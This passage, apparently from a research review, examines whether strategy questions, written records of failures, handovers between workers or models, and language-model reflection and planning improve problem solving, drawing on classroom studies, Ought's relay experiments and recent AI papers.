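The four students who learned the strategies solved an average of 2.25 more problems than before, and the other three solved no more than before. Each of the four improved more than any of the other three, which would happen by chance only once in 35 times. But the experiment is tiny, and two of the four had solved no problems beforehand and finished level with two students who hadn't learned the strategies.

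The sessions make the effect more convincing. One problem was to find the number of subsets of a set with n elements. Sets with 0, 1, 2 and 3 elements have 1, 2, 4 and 8 subsets, so trying small values of n quickly suggests 2ⁿ. All four trained students solved it. None of the other three tried small values, although they had seen that method work on four practice problems and could later recite some of those problems almost word for word. Practice with solutions had not been enough to teach them the strategy.

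Another problem asked for a proof that (p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1)/pqrs is at least 16 for positive numbers. With only one variable, (x² + 1)/x is at least 2, because (x − 1)² can't be negative. Multiplying four such inequalities gives the proof. Three of the four trained students solved this. One of them began with a long algebraic calculation even though the list of strategies was in front of her. She looked at the list only when the experimenter told her five minutes had passed, then found the right strategy and solved the problem.

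Everyone heard a reminder every five minutes to stop, look over their work and decide whether to continue. The trained students were also told to look over the list. Schoenfeld thinks they would have failed on several problems without these reminders. The experiment therefore shows that a short list of strategies can help when students are reminded to consult it, but not that they will remember to do so themselves.

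The results also differed between strategies. Both groups did about equally well on the problem that called for a proof by contradiction, and the training in subgoals was inadequate. The subgoals strategy included splitting a problem into easier results that together give the answer, as every worker in HCH is supposed to do. Schoenfeld concluded that "subgoals" was a label for a class of different skills, and that it had been naive to expect students to learn them from five practice problems.

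### Classroom trials

Later researchers tested similar questions with much larger groups. Teaching with these questions is called metacognitive instruction, because students learn to plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking. *IMPROVE*, a well-known method that Mevarech and Kramarski introduced in 1997, combines such questions with group work and regular feedback. Mempowered, a website about memory and learning, gives examples such as "What strategies are appropriate for solving this problem and why?" and "why am I stuck?"

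Mevarech and Kramarski tried IMPROVE in two studies of seventh-grade classes, one with 247 students and the other with 265 over a full school year. In both, IMPROVE students did significantly better than students who received ordinary teaching. But the IMPROVE students also had more feedback, remedial work and discussion with classmates, any of which could have helped.

Random assignment doesn't always solve this problem. Mevarech and Fridkin's *The effects of IMPROVE on mathematical knowledge, mathematical reasoning and meta-cognition* compared IMPROVE with traditional teaching of the same material among 81 students on a pre-college course. They randomly divided the students into two groups, then randomly chose which group would get IMPROVE. With only one group for each method, it is hard to separate the method's effect from that of a good teacher or an unusually lively class.

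A 2003 experiment by Mevarech and Kramarski came closer to testing the questions themselves. The students, Israeli eighth-graders, all worked in groups. Some used metacognitive questions and others studied worked examples. Mempowered reports that those who used the questions did significantly better, and that weaker students benefited most. The stronger students may already have been asking themselves such questions while they studied the examples.

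Summaries of many studies give a fairly large average effect. The Queen Rania Foundation, an education charity in Jordan, puts it at 0.58 standard deviations across all school subjects, which it translates into seven extra months of progress (*Metacognition and self-regulation*). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who received this teaching would do better than about 72% of those who didn't.

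The effects vary widely around the average. The Queen Rania Foundation lists a 1992 study of students with low mathematical ability that found effects of 3.95 and 3.88. On the same bell curve, an effect of 3.95 would put the average student who received the teaching above all but about one in 25,000 of those who did not. Teachers can't reasonably expect that from a few good questions. An effect this large may reflect how closely the test matched the lessons more than what students can do with an unfamiliar problem.

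The lessons also vary widely. The *Metacognition and self regulation evidence review* includes 72 studies of problem solving, often in mathematics, in which teachers combined thinking aloud with worked examples, group work and other help. These studies are good evidence that teaching students to manage their own work is useful, but much weaker evidence about the effect of asking "what should be tried next?" on its own. Most ordinary school mathematics also needs little exploratory search.

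### New subjects

If asking strategy questions were a general skill, students who learned it in one subject should do better in others. Schoenfeld's review cites two early studies, by Wilson in 1967 and Smith in 1973, in which students did not transfer the supposedly general strategies they had learned to new areas.

A later study by Lester, Garofalo and Kroll helps to explain why. They spent 16.1 hours over 12 weeks teaching two seventh-grade classes to monitor their own problem solving. They concluded that students learn to manage their thinking as they come to understand the mathematical concepts, and that such teaching works best within a particular subject. Teachers also found it hard to keep demonstrating good strategy when students were struggling with the basic material.

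Some of what looks like strategy is just familiarity with the subject. In an experiment by Hinsley, Hayes and Simon, a person heard only the words "a river steamer" and predicted a problem about travelling upstream and downstream. That person already had a good idea of what to do without choosing among strategies, much as a chess master recognises a position. Schoenfeld thinks mathematicians depend on such recognition for routine work but also use many strategies on harder problems. He attributes success or failure to some combination of knowledge, strategies, monitoring and beliefs about mathematics (Schoenfeld, 2014), so improving one may not help someone who lacks another.

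Sometimes a different question brings out knowledge that people already have. Researchers asked 17 experienced engineers to write an equation for the statement that for every four people who bought sandwiches, five bought hamburgers. Only nine got it right. The next day, without discussing the first problem, the engineers wrote a computer program to calculate the number of beer drinkers from the number of people drinking spirits, given a ratio of 11 to 6. All 17 succeeded. They understood ratios when they thought of one number as the input and the other as the output. The two problems weren't identical, and the engineers might have done better on any second attempt, but the result fits Pólya's advice to restate a problem.

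Restating a problem cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. In his foreword to Pólya, Stewart describes how a colleague showed him a diagram of a system from astronomy with eight repeating motions, five stable and three unstable. Both men knew of the same pattern in another area of mathematics, Hopf bifurcation, where a steady system starts to wobble. The obvious explanation turned out to be wrong, but the resemblance led to a research programme that had already lasted three years. Stewart argues that someone had to have both examples in mind at once to notice the connection.

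A tree of short-lived workers could try to make up for this by comparing every pair of systems its members know. A worker could match "five stable, three unstable" in two descriptions without understanding either system, but only if someone had thought to write those numbers down.

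## Whether a written record can answer "what has failed?"

A new worker can't remember what earlier workers tried, so asking what has failed is useful only if somebody wrote the answer down in a form the worker can read in the time available.

### How much a successor has to know

Vaniver, who had sketched how copies of Hugh might prove a conjecture through lemmas, doubted that short-lived workers could pass on a creative search. Vaniver described such a search as having "wide" state, meaning that the searcher has to keep in mind the current position, the places already visited, and earlier judgements about where to go. A scientist might need a week to take all this in. If scientists vanish after a week, each one would spend the whole week reading, then hand over to a successor who does the same.

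Vaniver's contrasting example is the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan within a set of limits. Suppose a workshop earns 3 per chair and 2 per stool, and can make at most four items, of which at most three can be chairs. After one step of the algorithm, its whole state fits in this table:

| | Chairs | Stools | Spare items | Spare chairs | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
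| Spare items | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chairs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Profit | 0 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The plan so far is three chairs, for a profit of 9. The −2 means that each stool would add 2 to the profit, and the first row has room for one. A new worker can add the stool, update the table, and see that the bottom row has no negative numbers, so 11 is the best possible profit. The worker doesn't need to know how earlier workers reached the table.

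Notes on a creative search tend to grow. Suppose people work on a problem one after another, and each has ten minutes, adds a page of notes, and needs a minute to read each earlier page. The first worker has ten minutes for the problem, the second has nine, and the eleventh has none. Together they spend at most 55 minutes on the problem, however many people join. If they keep the notes to two pages, everyone has at least eight minutes, but somebody has to decide what to leave out.

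Christiano answered that the state could be spread over many agents, so that nobody has to read all of it. Ten workers could hold one page each, and an eleventh could ask them all whether anyone had tried a certain approach. He said that whether this works is an open question. He also challenged Vaniver, much as he did Alex Zhu, to name some scientific understanding that a group couldn't divide among its members.

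Workers can easily find out this way whether anyone has tried an approach, because they can check each page separately. It is harder to find out what ten failures have in common. Workers could compare the ten pages in pairs, which takes 45 comparisons, but they might miss a pattern that appears only across four or five failures.

### Ten minutes each

In late 2018, Ought tested handovers with puzzles from Project Euler, the source of the cube puzzle. Each player worked for ten minutes in a shared document and code editor, then left the problem to the next player. According to Ought, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, spending about 47 hours in total. (A later count gives 103 people and 48 hours.) They solved four of the problems.

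One player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem, while the relay used nearly 12 hours for each problem it solved. This comparison is unfair to the relay, because 15 of the problems got fewer than five attempts, so at most 40 minutes of work each. Some players also couldn't have solved the problems alone. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

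Ought saw a similar slowdown in Mosaic, its app for question trees. Reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours.

One relay player described opening a ten-page document that listed everything others had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had left a definite task. For one puzzle about primes, the task was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

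That player didn't need to know what had failed, because someone else had already used that knowledge to choose the task. The example is good evidence that a short-lived worker can carry out a well-chosen step, but weaker evidence that such workers can choose the steps, since whoever chose this one had to understand the puzzle first.

In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total on one problem. A mistake in a single line of code remained at the end because no player could find it in ten minutes. Workers in a question tree have similar trouble finding which answer was wrong. Ought lists three habits that seemed to help: spending part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next player, writing tests for parts of the solution, and marking which tasks were ready to start. A test for each part would have left the 41 players with less code to search for the mistake.

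### Handing unfinished work to another AI

Recent experiments with coding agents, which are language models that edit and run programs, compare different kinds of handover directly. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a Qwen model while it was fixing real software bugs. They saved the files at 181 such points and gave them to a fresh model, either alone or with one of three records: the full log, a free-form summary, or notes under fixed headings. This table gives the share of bugs fixed and the median number of events, meaning actions by the model and results from its tools:

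| New model | Files only | Full log | Summary | Notes under headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 | 51.4%, 53 | 50.8%, 55 |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 39 |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 | 43.6%, 123 | 44.8%, 125 |

Every kind of record saved a lot of work. The gains in bugs fixed were smaller, and for Qwen and Gemma only the full log made a statistically significant difference. The median first prompt was 87,000 characters with the full log, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of notes.

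Records often helped most after the first model had seen a test fail and begun to respond. At 31 such points, Devstral fixed 6 bugs from the files alone and 12 with either the full log or the summary. But Gemma fixed 12 from the files alone and 10 with the summary. KC and Budathoki found that short notes sometimes left out a crucial command or warning, and that the new model sometimes trusted a wrong interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach.

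A record can also hold back a more capable reader. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through similar tasks, always keeping the edited files. They measured how much of the gap between the two models' separate success rates the combined run closed:

| Switch | Full history | Summary by the first model | No history |
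|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.7 | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to the stronger Sol | 36% | 40% | 84% |
| Opus 4.7 to the weaker Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to the weaker Luna | 79% | 72% | 53% |

The stronger models did best with no history, while the weaker ones did worst without it. Opus did better still when it restarted from the original files. This cost $0.90 per task, including the money already spent on Haiku, compared with $1.61 for continuing from the full history. But in a separate test on web research, Sol closed 96% of the gap when given Luna's full history. Perhaps the facts a weaker model has looked up help a stronger model more than the weaker model's attempted repairs do.

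In HCH every worker is a copy of the same person, so differences in ability matter less. But amplification trains a better model each round, and a later model may be less likely to try something it could do if a stored record shows that an earlier model couldn't do it.

### Logs of dead ends in research

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a record helps agents on five machine-learning research tasks with automatic scoring. Two agents received the same reference solution, one with a record of earlier agents' dead ends and partial successes, the other with an ordinary paper-style description. The agent with the record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one task, the agent without it tried an approach that failed after 19 minutes, then tried it again after 350 minutes, having forgotten the first failure.

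With the newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent with the record finished ahead on three tasks and behind on two. The older Sonnet 4.5 did better with the record on both of those two. One of them was to compute running totals quickly. On that task, the Sonnet 4.6 agent with the record kept to a design the record recommended, while the one without it thought of compressing the inputs to eight bits, which was not in the record. Similarly, in an experiment where each person passed on advice about using a tool, a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, possibly because they experimented less.

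Other researchers have tried shorter records. In Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, one agent studies a failed attempt and writes a record, and a fresh agent must say whether it accepts the record before trying again. On 38 scientific programming tasks, the results were:

| What the agent had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 12 |
| Second attempt, with no record | 12 |
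| Second attempt, with a record of one failure | 14 |
| Up to three attempts, with raw code and error messages | 17 |
| A further attempt, with one record of three failures | 18 |

An agent given the record of three failures did better on one task than an agent given the raw feedback, but it also had an extra attempt, which might account for the difference. One case shows more clearly how such a record can help. Three attempts to predict one person's brain signals from another's had used versions of the same kind of neural network, and all had run out of time. The agent writing the record saw that all three had required too much computation for the processor, and suggested simple linear regression. The next agent tried this and succeeded.

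Wang also tried three problems about waves that obey a pair of linked equations. Agents solved none of them without records, one with records of successes, and all three with records of failures. However, some of the failure records also named a remedy. For the problem of a steep front meeting a wave, one record gave a setting that had already worked from the same kind of starting front, so the agent's success there doesn't show that knowing the failed attempts would have been enough.

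Agents can also repeat rejected changes despite having a record of them. Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, counted how often an agent did this without giving a new reason. In one small test with ten proposals per condition, the agent repeated rejected changes seven times with no memory, seven times with a summary of earlier trials, and eight times when the summary included reasons for the failures. Wong suggests the agent may have become fixated on the failures it read about. On another task, the agent made the fewest repeats with a summary in two of three runs, though some of the changes counted could not have had any effect.

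Knowing what failed doesn't always lead to a better idea, either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, experts found the agents' first hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the agents struggled to find new approaches once experiments had disproved those hypotheses. The agents also could no longer use some of their instructions after compressing their histories.

### What to write down

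Some logs have no place for failures. In the template from *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), a research agent lists completed work, decisions and edited files. Wong ran two sets of trials, 50 in total, with a log that kept only valid results. The 43 trials that failed left no trace. In one set all 30 failed, so the log was empty, as if nobody had run anything. *XScientist* (2026) describes a format that can also record bugs and abandoned branches. A successor who sees only the final success can't tell whether someone changed the measure of success halfway through.

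A useful entry begins with exactly what the worker tried and how much effort it took. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reads its log at the start of every session and records each change with its computing budget and result. Without the budget, a reader couldn't tell whether "it didn't work" describes a month's effort or a ten-second trial.

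The entry also needs a reason for the failure, with the evidence attached. Agents often get the reason wrong. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes agents that blamed an irrelevant cause, or praised a wasteful search as a good strategy, and then stored the mistake as a rule. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), lessons from failed runs helped agents more than lessons from successful ones. But when agents stored only the lessons, those from failures also caused the most regressions, at rates of 9.3% and 9.4% on two sets of tasks. If the entry keeps the original evidence, a later worker can check whether the lesson follows from it.

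Finally, the entry should state what the failure rules out. Wang's records distinguish failures of one attempt, of an approach under certain conditions, and of the whole approach. Conditions can also change after someone writes the record. In *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), summaries of earlier work misled agents about which tools were currently available, while full logs neither helped nor hurt.

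Suppose, for example, that a worker tries to factor 8047 as a difference of squares, tests every square from 90² to 120², and finds nothing. The number being squared is the average of the two factors, so this rules out every pair that averages 120 or less. Any remaining pair must include a factor of 40 or less. A successor who reads this in the record has only 12 primes to try, one of which, 13, is a factor. If the worker records only "difference of squares failed", the successor can't rule out any of the 24 primes below the square root of 8047.

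## Whether language models search better by planning and reflecting without outside feedback

The most useful records of failure usually include something a worker learned by running code, such as an error message or a timeout. A worker in a question tree often has no such feedback and can only think again. Researchers can test how much thinking again helps by giving one language model the same problem many times and changing only the instructions.

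Studies often mix four ways of using a model. If the task is to factor 8051, they are:

- planning, where the model decides on a method before it starts;
- review without feedback, where it answers, rereads its answer and looks for mistakes;
- review with external feedback, where a program multiplies the proposed factors and reports the product before the model tries again;
- repeated sampling, where the model starts from scratch several times, and a vote or a check picks one answer.

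Planning and reviewing take extra computation, which can help even if the model only uses it to start over. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, its attempts are independent, and all its wrong attempts give the same wrong answer. A majority vote over three attempts is then right 64.8% of the time. With a checker that recognises right answers, three attempts succeed 93.6% of the time. A method that triples the computation and raises accuracy from 60% to 64% therefore does worse than a simple majority vote. To show that planning or reviewing helps, a study has to compare it with repeated sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

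### Reviewing an answer with nothing new to go on

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again. This table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
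| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-2, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Having the models review their answers twice took five calls instead of one and made the answers worse. Other wordings of the review request sometimes did less harm, but none improved on the first answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right.

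Some earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each of these questions has five options, so telling the model that its answer is wrong rules one out. Two more random guesses among the remaining options would fix half of its mistakes and raise its score to 87.9%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from telling the model when its answer was wrong.

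Other gains disappeared when Huang and colleagues made the comparisons fairer. When three copies of a model debated their answers to school mathematics problems for two rounds, they used nine responses and scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%. In an earlier study of a writing task, having the model review its work raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the review prompt explained the task better than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues improved the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before review and 75.1 after it.

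### Where Reflexion got its feedback

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a well-known method, had much better results. Its agent attempts a task, writes a note about what went wrong, and reads its latest notes before trying again.

In a text game about household tasks, one agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up a mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried unsuccessfully to use the lamp there. The agent then noted that it should have found the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. It succeeded on the next attempt. With such notes, agents completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of trials. Agents that started over without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials.

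The note contained answers to both "what has failed?" and "what should be tried next?", but the agent had found the lamp only by going there. The game also signaled when agents had completed a task. In a test of general knowledge, a program compared the agent's answers with the correct ones and gave it the result. In programming, the agent wrote and ran its own tests.

Shinn and colleagues separated the effects of tests and written reflection on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

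| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 60% | 52% |
| With tests | 60% | 68% |

The difference between 60% and 68% is only four problems, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it fits the results of Huang and colleagues. Without tests, the agent had no way to check whether its program already worked, and it made harmful changes. When it had tests but didn't reflect, the tests showed that something was wrong, but the agent didn't use this information well.

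Bad tests can mislead an agent too. Reflexion raised the success rate from 80% to 91% on one set of Python problems but lowered it from 80% to 77% on another. The rate fell on the second set because 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on the first.

Shinn and colleagues also tried Reflexion on an online shopping task, where agents had to find products that matched a customer's request. They stopped after four trials because the agents weren't improving or writing useful notes. They concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of diversity and exploration.

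### When a second look helps

A simple model explains why the same review can help one worker and harm another. Suppose a worker's first answer is right with probability *a*. A review keeps a right answer with probability *k* and fixes a wrong one with probability *f*. After one review, the chance of a right answer is

*ak* + (1 − *a*)*f*

This helps only if *a* is below *f*/(1 − *k* + *f*). With *k* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the limit is two thirds. A worker who starts at 60% rises to 62%, but one who starts at 80% falls to 76%. More reviews bring both closer to two thirds.

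GPT-4 scored 95.5% on the school mathematics before reviewing its answers, so a review could make far more right answers wrong than it could correct. A review that corrected half of the mistakes would still have lowered the score if it changed more than 2.4% of the right answers to wrong ones.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) considers the case where the worker never spoils a right answer, so *k* = 1. After *t* reviews, the chance of a right answer is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵗ(1 − *a*), which approaches 1 as long as *f* is above zero. The worker who starts at 60% and fixes a fifth of the remaining mistakes each time reaches about 96% after ten reviews. A perfect checker would make this possible, since the worker could stop as soon as the checker accepted an answer.

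*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in experiments on questions that require several facts. Reflection usually helped when most of a model's sampled answers were wrong, and often did harm when at least half were right. A model that could answer "am I probably wrong?" could use the answer to decide when to reflect, but the models in Huang's study lacked this judgement.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on tasks that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. Reviewing their own answers helped the models most on SAT, the logic problem from the solver competitions, where a model can check a solution by going through the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. No model spoiled more than 2.1% of its answers on SAT. On other reasoning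 tests, review spoiled up to 13.25%, and the gains were smaller and less reliable.

Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with fresh attempts, but their results allow a rough comparison. Two independent attempts at Mistral's first-try accuracy could solve at most 57% of the formulas, even if a perfect checker chose between them. Mistral solved 65% after review, so it probably solved more than it would have by starting over once, unless its second response used much more computation. For Haiku, the same limit is 94%, almost exactly what it scored after review.

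When asked to reconsider its first clue in Codenames, a word game where a clue has no single right answer, Haiku changed it in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. A request to reconsider can make a model change its answer even when there is no reason to.

Models can also revise an answer without correcting what was wrong with it. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) used an open-ended task in which models had to avoid copying existing test questions. Reflection raised their scores, but 85% of the attempts repeated the same type of mistake. One model mentioned the rule against copying while choosing a question that broke it. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

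### Starting over or improving the last attempt

An exploratory worker needs new approaches as well as corrections, and seeing an earlier attempt may make new approaches harder to find. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with a chain in which each attempt follows the last. For the same number of solutions, independent attempts did better on competition mathematics and programming. In mathematics, simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix problems.

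The researchers tested three possible explanations. Independent attempts might have done better because a vote or a score selected the final answer, but using the same selection for the chains didn't close the gap. The longer text that models had to read didn't explain it either. When the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved about as many as before. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that models process.)

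The remaining explanation was that models explored less after seeing earlier answers. Their solutions became more alike, and they spent less time thinking. In one chain, a model estimated the number of solutions to an equation by assuming they were evenly distributed. It got 147 instead of the correct 735, then repeated the argument and answer on the next attempt. In another, the fifth, seventh and eighth attempts contained the same program, although the model repeatedly received feedback that it failed.

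With better feedback, chains caught up with independent attempts for two of the three models. Gu and colleagues provided this feedback by showing models the errors from a complete set of tests, including tests that would normally be hidden. However, they compared equal numbers of solutions, not equal amounts of computation, and the chains probably used fewer tokens because the models thought less on later attempts.

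*CoRefine* (2026) comes closer to comparing methods at equal compute, and its results favour revision. Its system uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop revising. On a difficult mathematics competition, the system beat a vote over 20 attempts by 11.7 percentage points with almost the same number of tokens. On an easier one, it scored 90.0%, compared with 90.6% for the vote, while using about a fifth as many tokens. Revising can therefore be worthwhile when something indicates which answers need more work.

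The choice also depends on how often the separate attempts fail together. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this with an invented example in which a short attempt is wrong 16% of the time and longer thinking can't get the error rate below 8%. If attempts fail independently, a large enough vote removes almost all the errors. If all the attempts instead succeed or fail together 20% of the time, voting leaves an error rate of about 3%, which is still better than thinking longer. If they do so half the time, voting leaves slightly more than 8%, and longer thinking is better.

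Attempts may all fail because they use the same bad approach. Asking a strategy question could reduce this risk by getting workers to try different approaches, even if the answer doesn't identify the best one.

### Plans from a stronger model and from the model itself

Planning prompts have a model write a strategy before it starts, but a plan helps only if it is better than what the model would have done anyway. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) tested this with a diffusion language model, which fills in its whole answer gradually instead of writing one word after another. The model solved 75.6% of school mathematics problems without a plan and 74.9% with a plan it had written itself.

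Plans from a stronger model helped, and even 25-token plans raised the score by 3.9 points. Some plans contained the answer, but the model also scored 80.1% on the problems where the plan didn't. Plans made the results worse when the planner was weaker than about Anthropic's small Haiku models. So the benefit came from the advice of a better problem solver, which a worker in HCH doesn't have.

Even a correct plan may not help much if the worker can't carry it out. In *SciTaRC*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote plans by hand, averaging almost ten steps, for 371 questions about tables in scientific papers. Giving models these plans brought only limited gains, because the models still made mistakes in the long calculations and a rigid plan sometimes disrupted their own reasoning. These questions need little exploration, but exploratory work also includes long calculations. *Strategy Executability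 in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes the related point that a strategy can be common in good solutions to a problem even if a particular model can't carry it out. The answer to "which approach looks promising?" therefore depends on which worker will try it.

Planning can also mean deciding how much effort to give each question, as copies in meta-execution must do with their budgets. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave models several questions and one shared budget. Asking them to plan how to divide the budget helped, especially when it was tighter. But the models mainly spread their effort more evenly rather than directing it to the questions most worth working on, and they still tended to take the questions in the order given.

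### Training a model to suggest approaches

Researchers have had more success when they train a model to make suggestions. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to propose hints and another to solve problems using them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The proposer's reward was the solver's success rate with the proposer's hint. A separate model checked that the hint didn't give away the answer. The solver earned a reward only for solving problems with a hint, so it couldn't benefit from learning to ignore the hints.

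One problem is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The hint was to describe each divisor by its exponents. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², each of the 15 divisors is 3 to a power from 0 to 4, times 5 to a power from 0 to 2. The set must then include at least one divisor with 3⁴ and at least one with 5².

There are 2¹⁵ sets. Of these, 2¹² have no divisor with 3⁴, 2¹⁰ have none with 5², and 2⁸ have neither. That leaves 2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904 suitable sets, so the probability is 27,904/32,768, or 109/128. The hint left a worker with a few simple subquestions but didn't contain the answer.

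This table shows the percentage solved on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students:

| Solver, based on Qwen3-1.7B | Without hints | With hints, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.75 | 36.25 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 37.92 | 34.90 |
| Trained to use hints | 38.04 | 42.45 |

Hints slightly improved the untrained solver's score on this exam but lowered it from 86.4% to 78.0% on an easier one, so the solver apparently has to learn to use them.

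Qu and colleagues also compared hints with repeated sampling, using the same number of attempts for each. Dividing the attempts among different hints solved 71% of the problems, compared with 65% without hints. With many more attempts, the figures were 87% and 82%. This is some of the best evidence that good strategy suggestions save work, but the comparison counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so to benefit in practice, someone would have to recognise the right one.

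The proposer's hints also helped o4-mini, a much stronger model, raising its score from 80.4% to 85.8%. So a weaker model can give useful advice to a stronger one. But the proposer had first learned from hints that o4-mini wrote after reading other models' attempts, then from the results of using hints. Much of its skill came from experience with problems that had known answers.

Other recent systems learn from experience in similar ways. *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) trains an evaluator to score a strategy before it is tried, using evidence of how earlier strategies turned out. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) rewards a planner for how much its reasoning helps a separate model. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026), the planner revises its plan as the work proceeds. The paper reports more stable reasoning on long problems than with a fixed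 plan from the same base model.

A model can also look up strategies in a library. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) builds one from records of past reasoning and reports gains in mathematics, science and coding, which grow with the size of the library. *MILES* (2026) finds that a library built in advance from GPT-4.1-mini's own solutions, without strategies from a stronger adviser, substantially improves that model's later results.

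*STAR-PólyaMath* (2026) uses a library of mathematical methods that its designers wrote in advance, so they had already answered much of "what could be tried?", as with any portfolio. One part of the system, the Meta-Strategist, can choose methods for a problem, such as looking for something that stays the same, and warn about common mistakes. Another part writes a plan, usually with six to ten steps. The program checks that the steps are in order and readable, but doesn't check the mathematics. A proof checker could verify a finished formal proof, but couldn't determine which method to try first.

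### Habits that help training succeed

Instead of using a separate planner, many recent models learn to change course while they reason. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines why this training works for some models and not others. The experiments used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32, because (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. There are at most 3,888 ways to combine all four numbers in three calculations, so the game requires real but limited search.

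Two small models, Qwen and Llama, started at similar low scores. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already showed more of four habits:

- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- verification, or checking results along the way;
- setting subgoals;
- working backwards from the target.

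When the researchers briefly trained Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, provided they showed the habits. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% when the examples were filled to the same length with meaningless placeholders, so longer responses alone couldn't explain the improvement.

This is strong evidence that knowing how to search can matter more than having seen correct solutions, at least for this game. It supports the view that people and programs learn what to try through practice, but practice worked only when the model already had some useful habits. It also gives some support to defenders of strategy questions, since examples of asking "is this working?" can start that learning.

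When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and working backwards. A puzzle this small may not need subgoals. The game also gives reliable feedback, since a player can calculate whether an expression reaches the target. Later in training, Qwen no longer had to write out the question of which strategy to try. It stopped commenting on each failed attempt and tried one combination after another.

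### Changing approach too soon

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* that models that write out long chains of thought can backtrack too much. These models often change direction with words like "alternatively", and their wrong responses contained far more of these changes than their right ones. In over 70% of wrong responses, the model had started at least one line of thought that could have led to the right answer, then dropped it, which the researchers call underthinking.

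Other models judged which lines of thought were promising, and their judgements were right about 82% of the time in a check on 90 responses. They knew the correct answer while judging, which may have made some abandoned ideas look better than they did at the time. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that early switching was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers.

These findings don't show that switching causes mistakes, because a model that is lost will naturally try more approaches. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the switching directly. For the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, they made words such as "alternatively" less likely, dividing their odds by about 20. On the 2024 AIME, this raised the accuracy of the model QwQ from 38.3% to 44.1%. Since they had also generated many responses to each problem, their results allow a comparison with repeated sampling:

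| QwQ on the 2024 AIME | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 38.3% | 44.1% |
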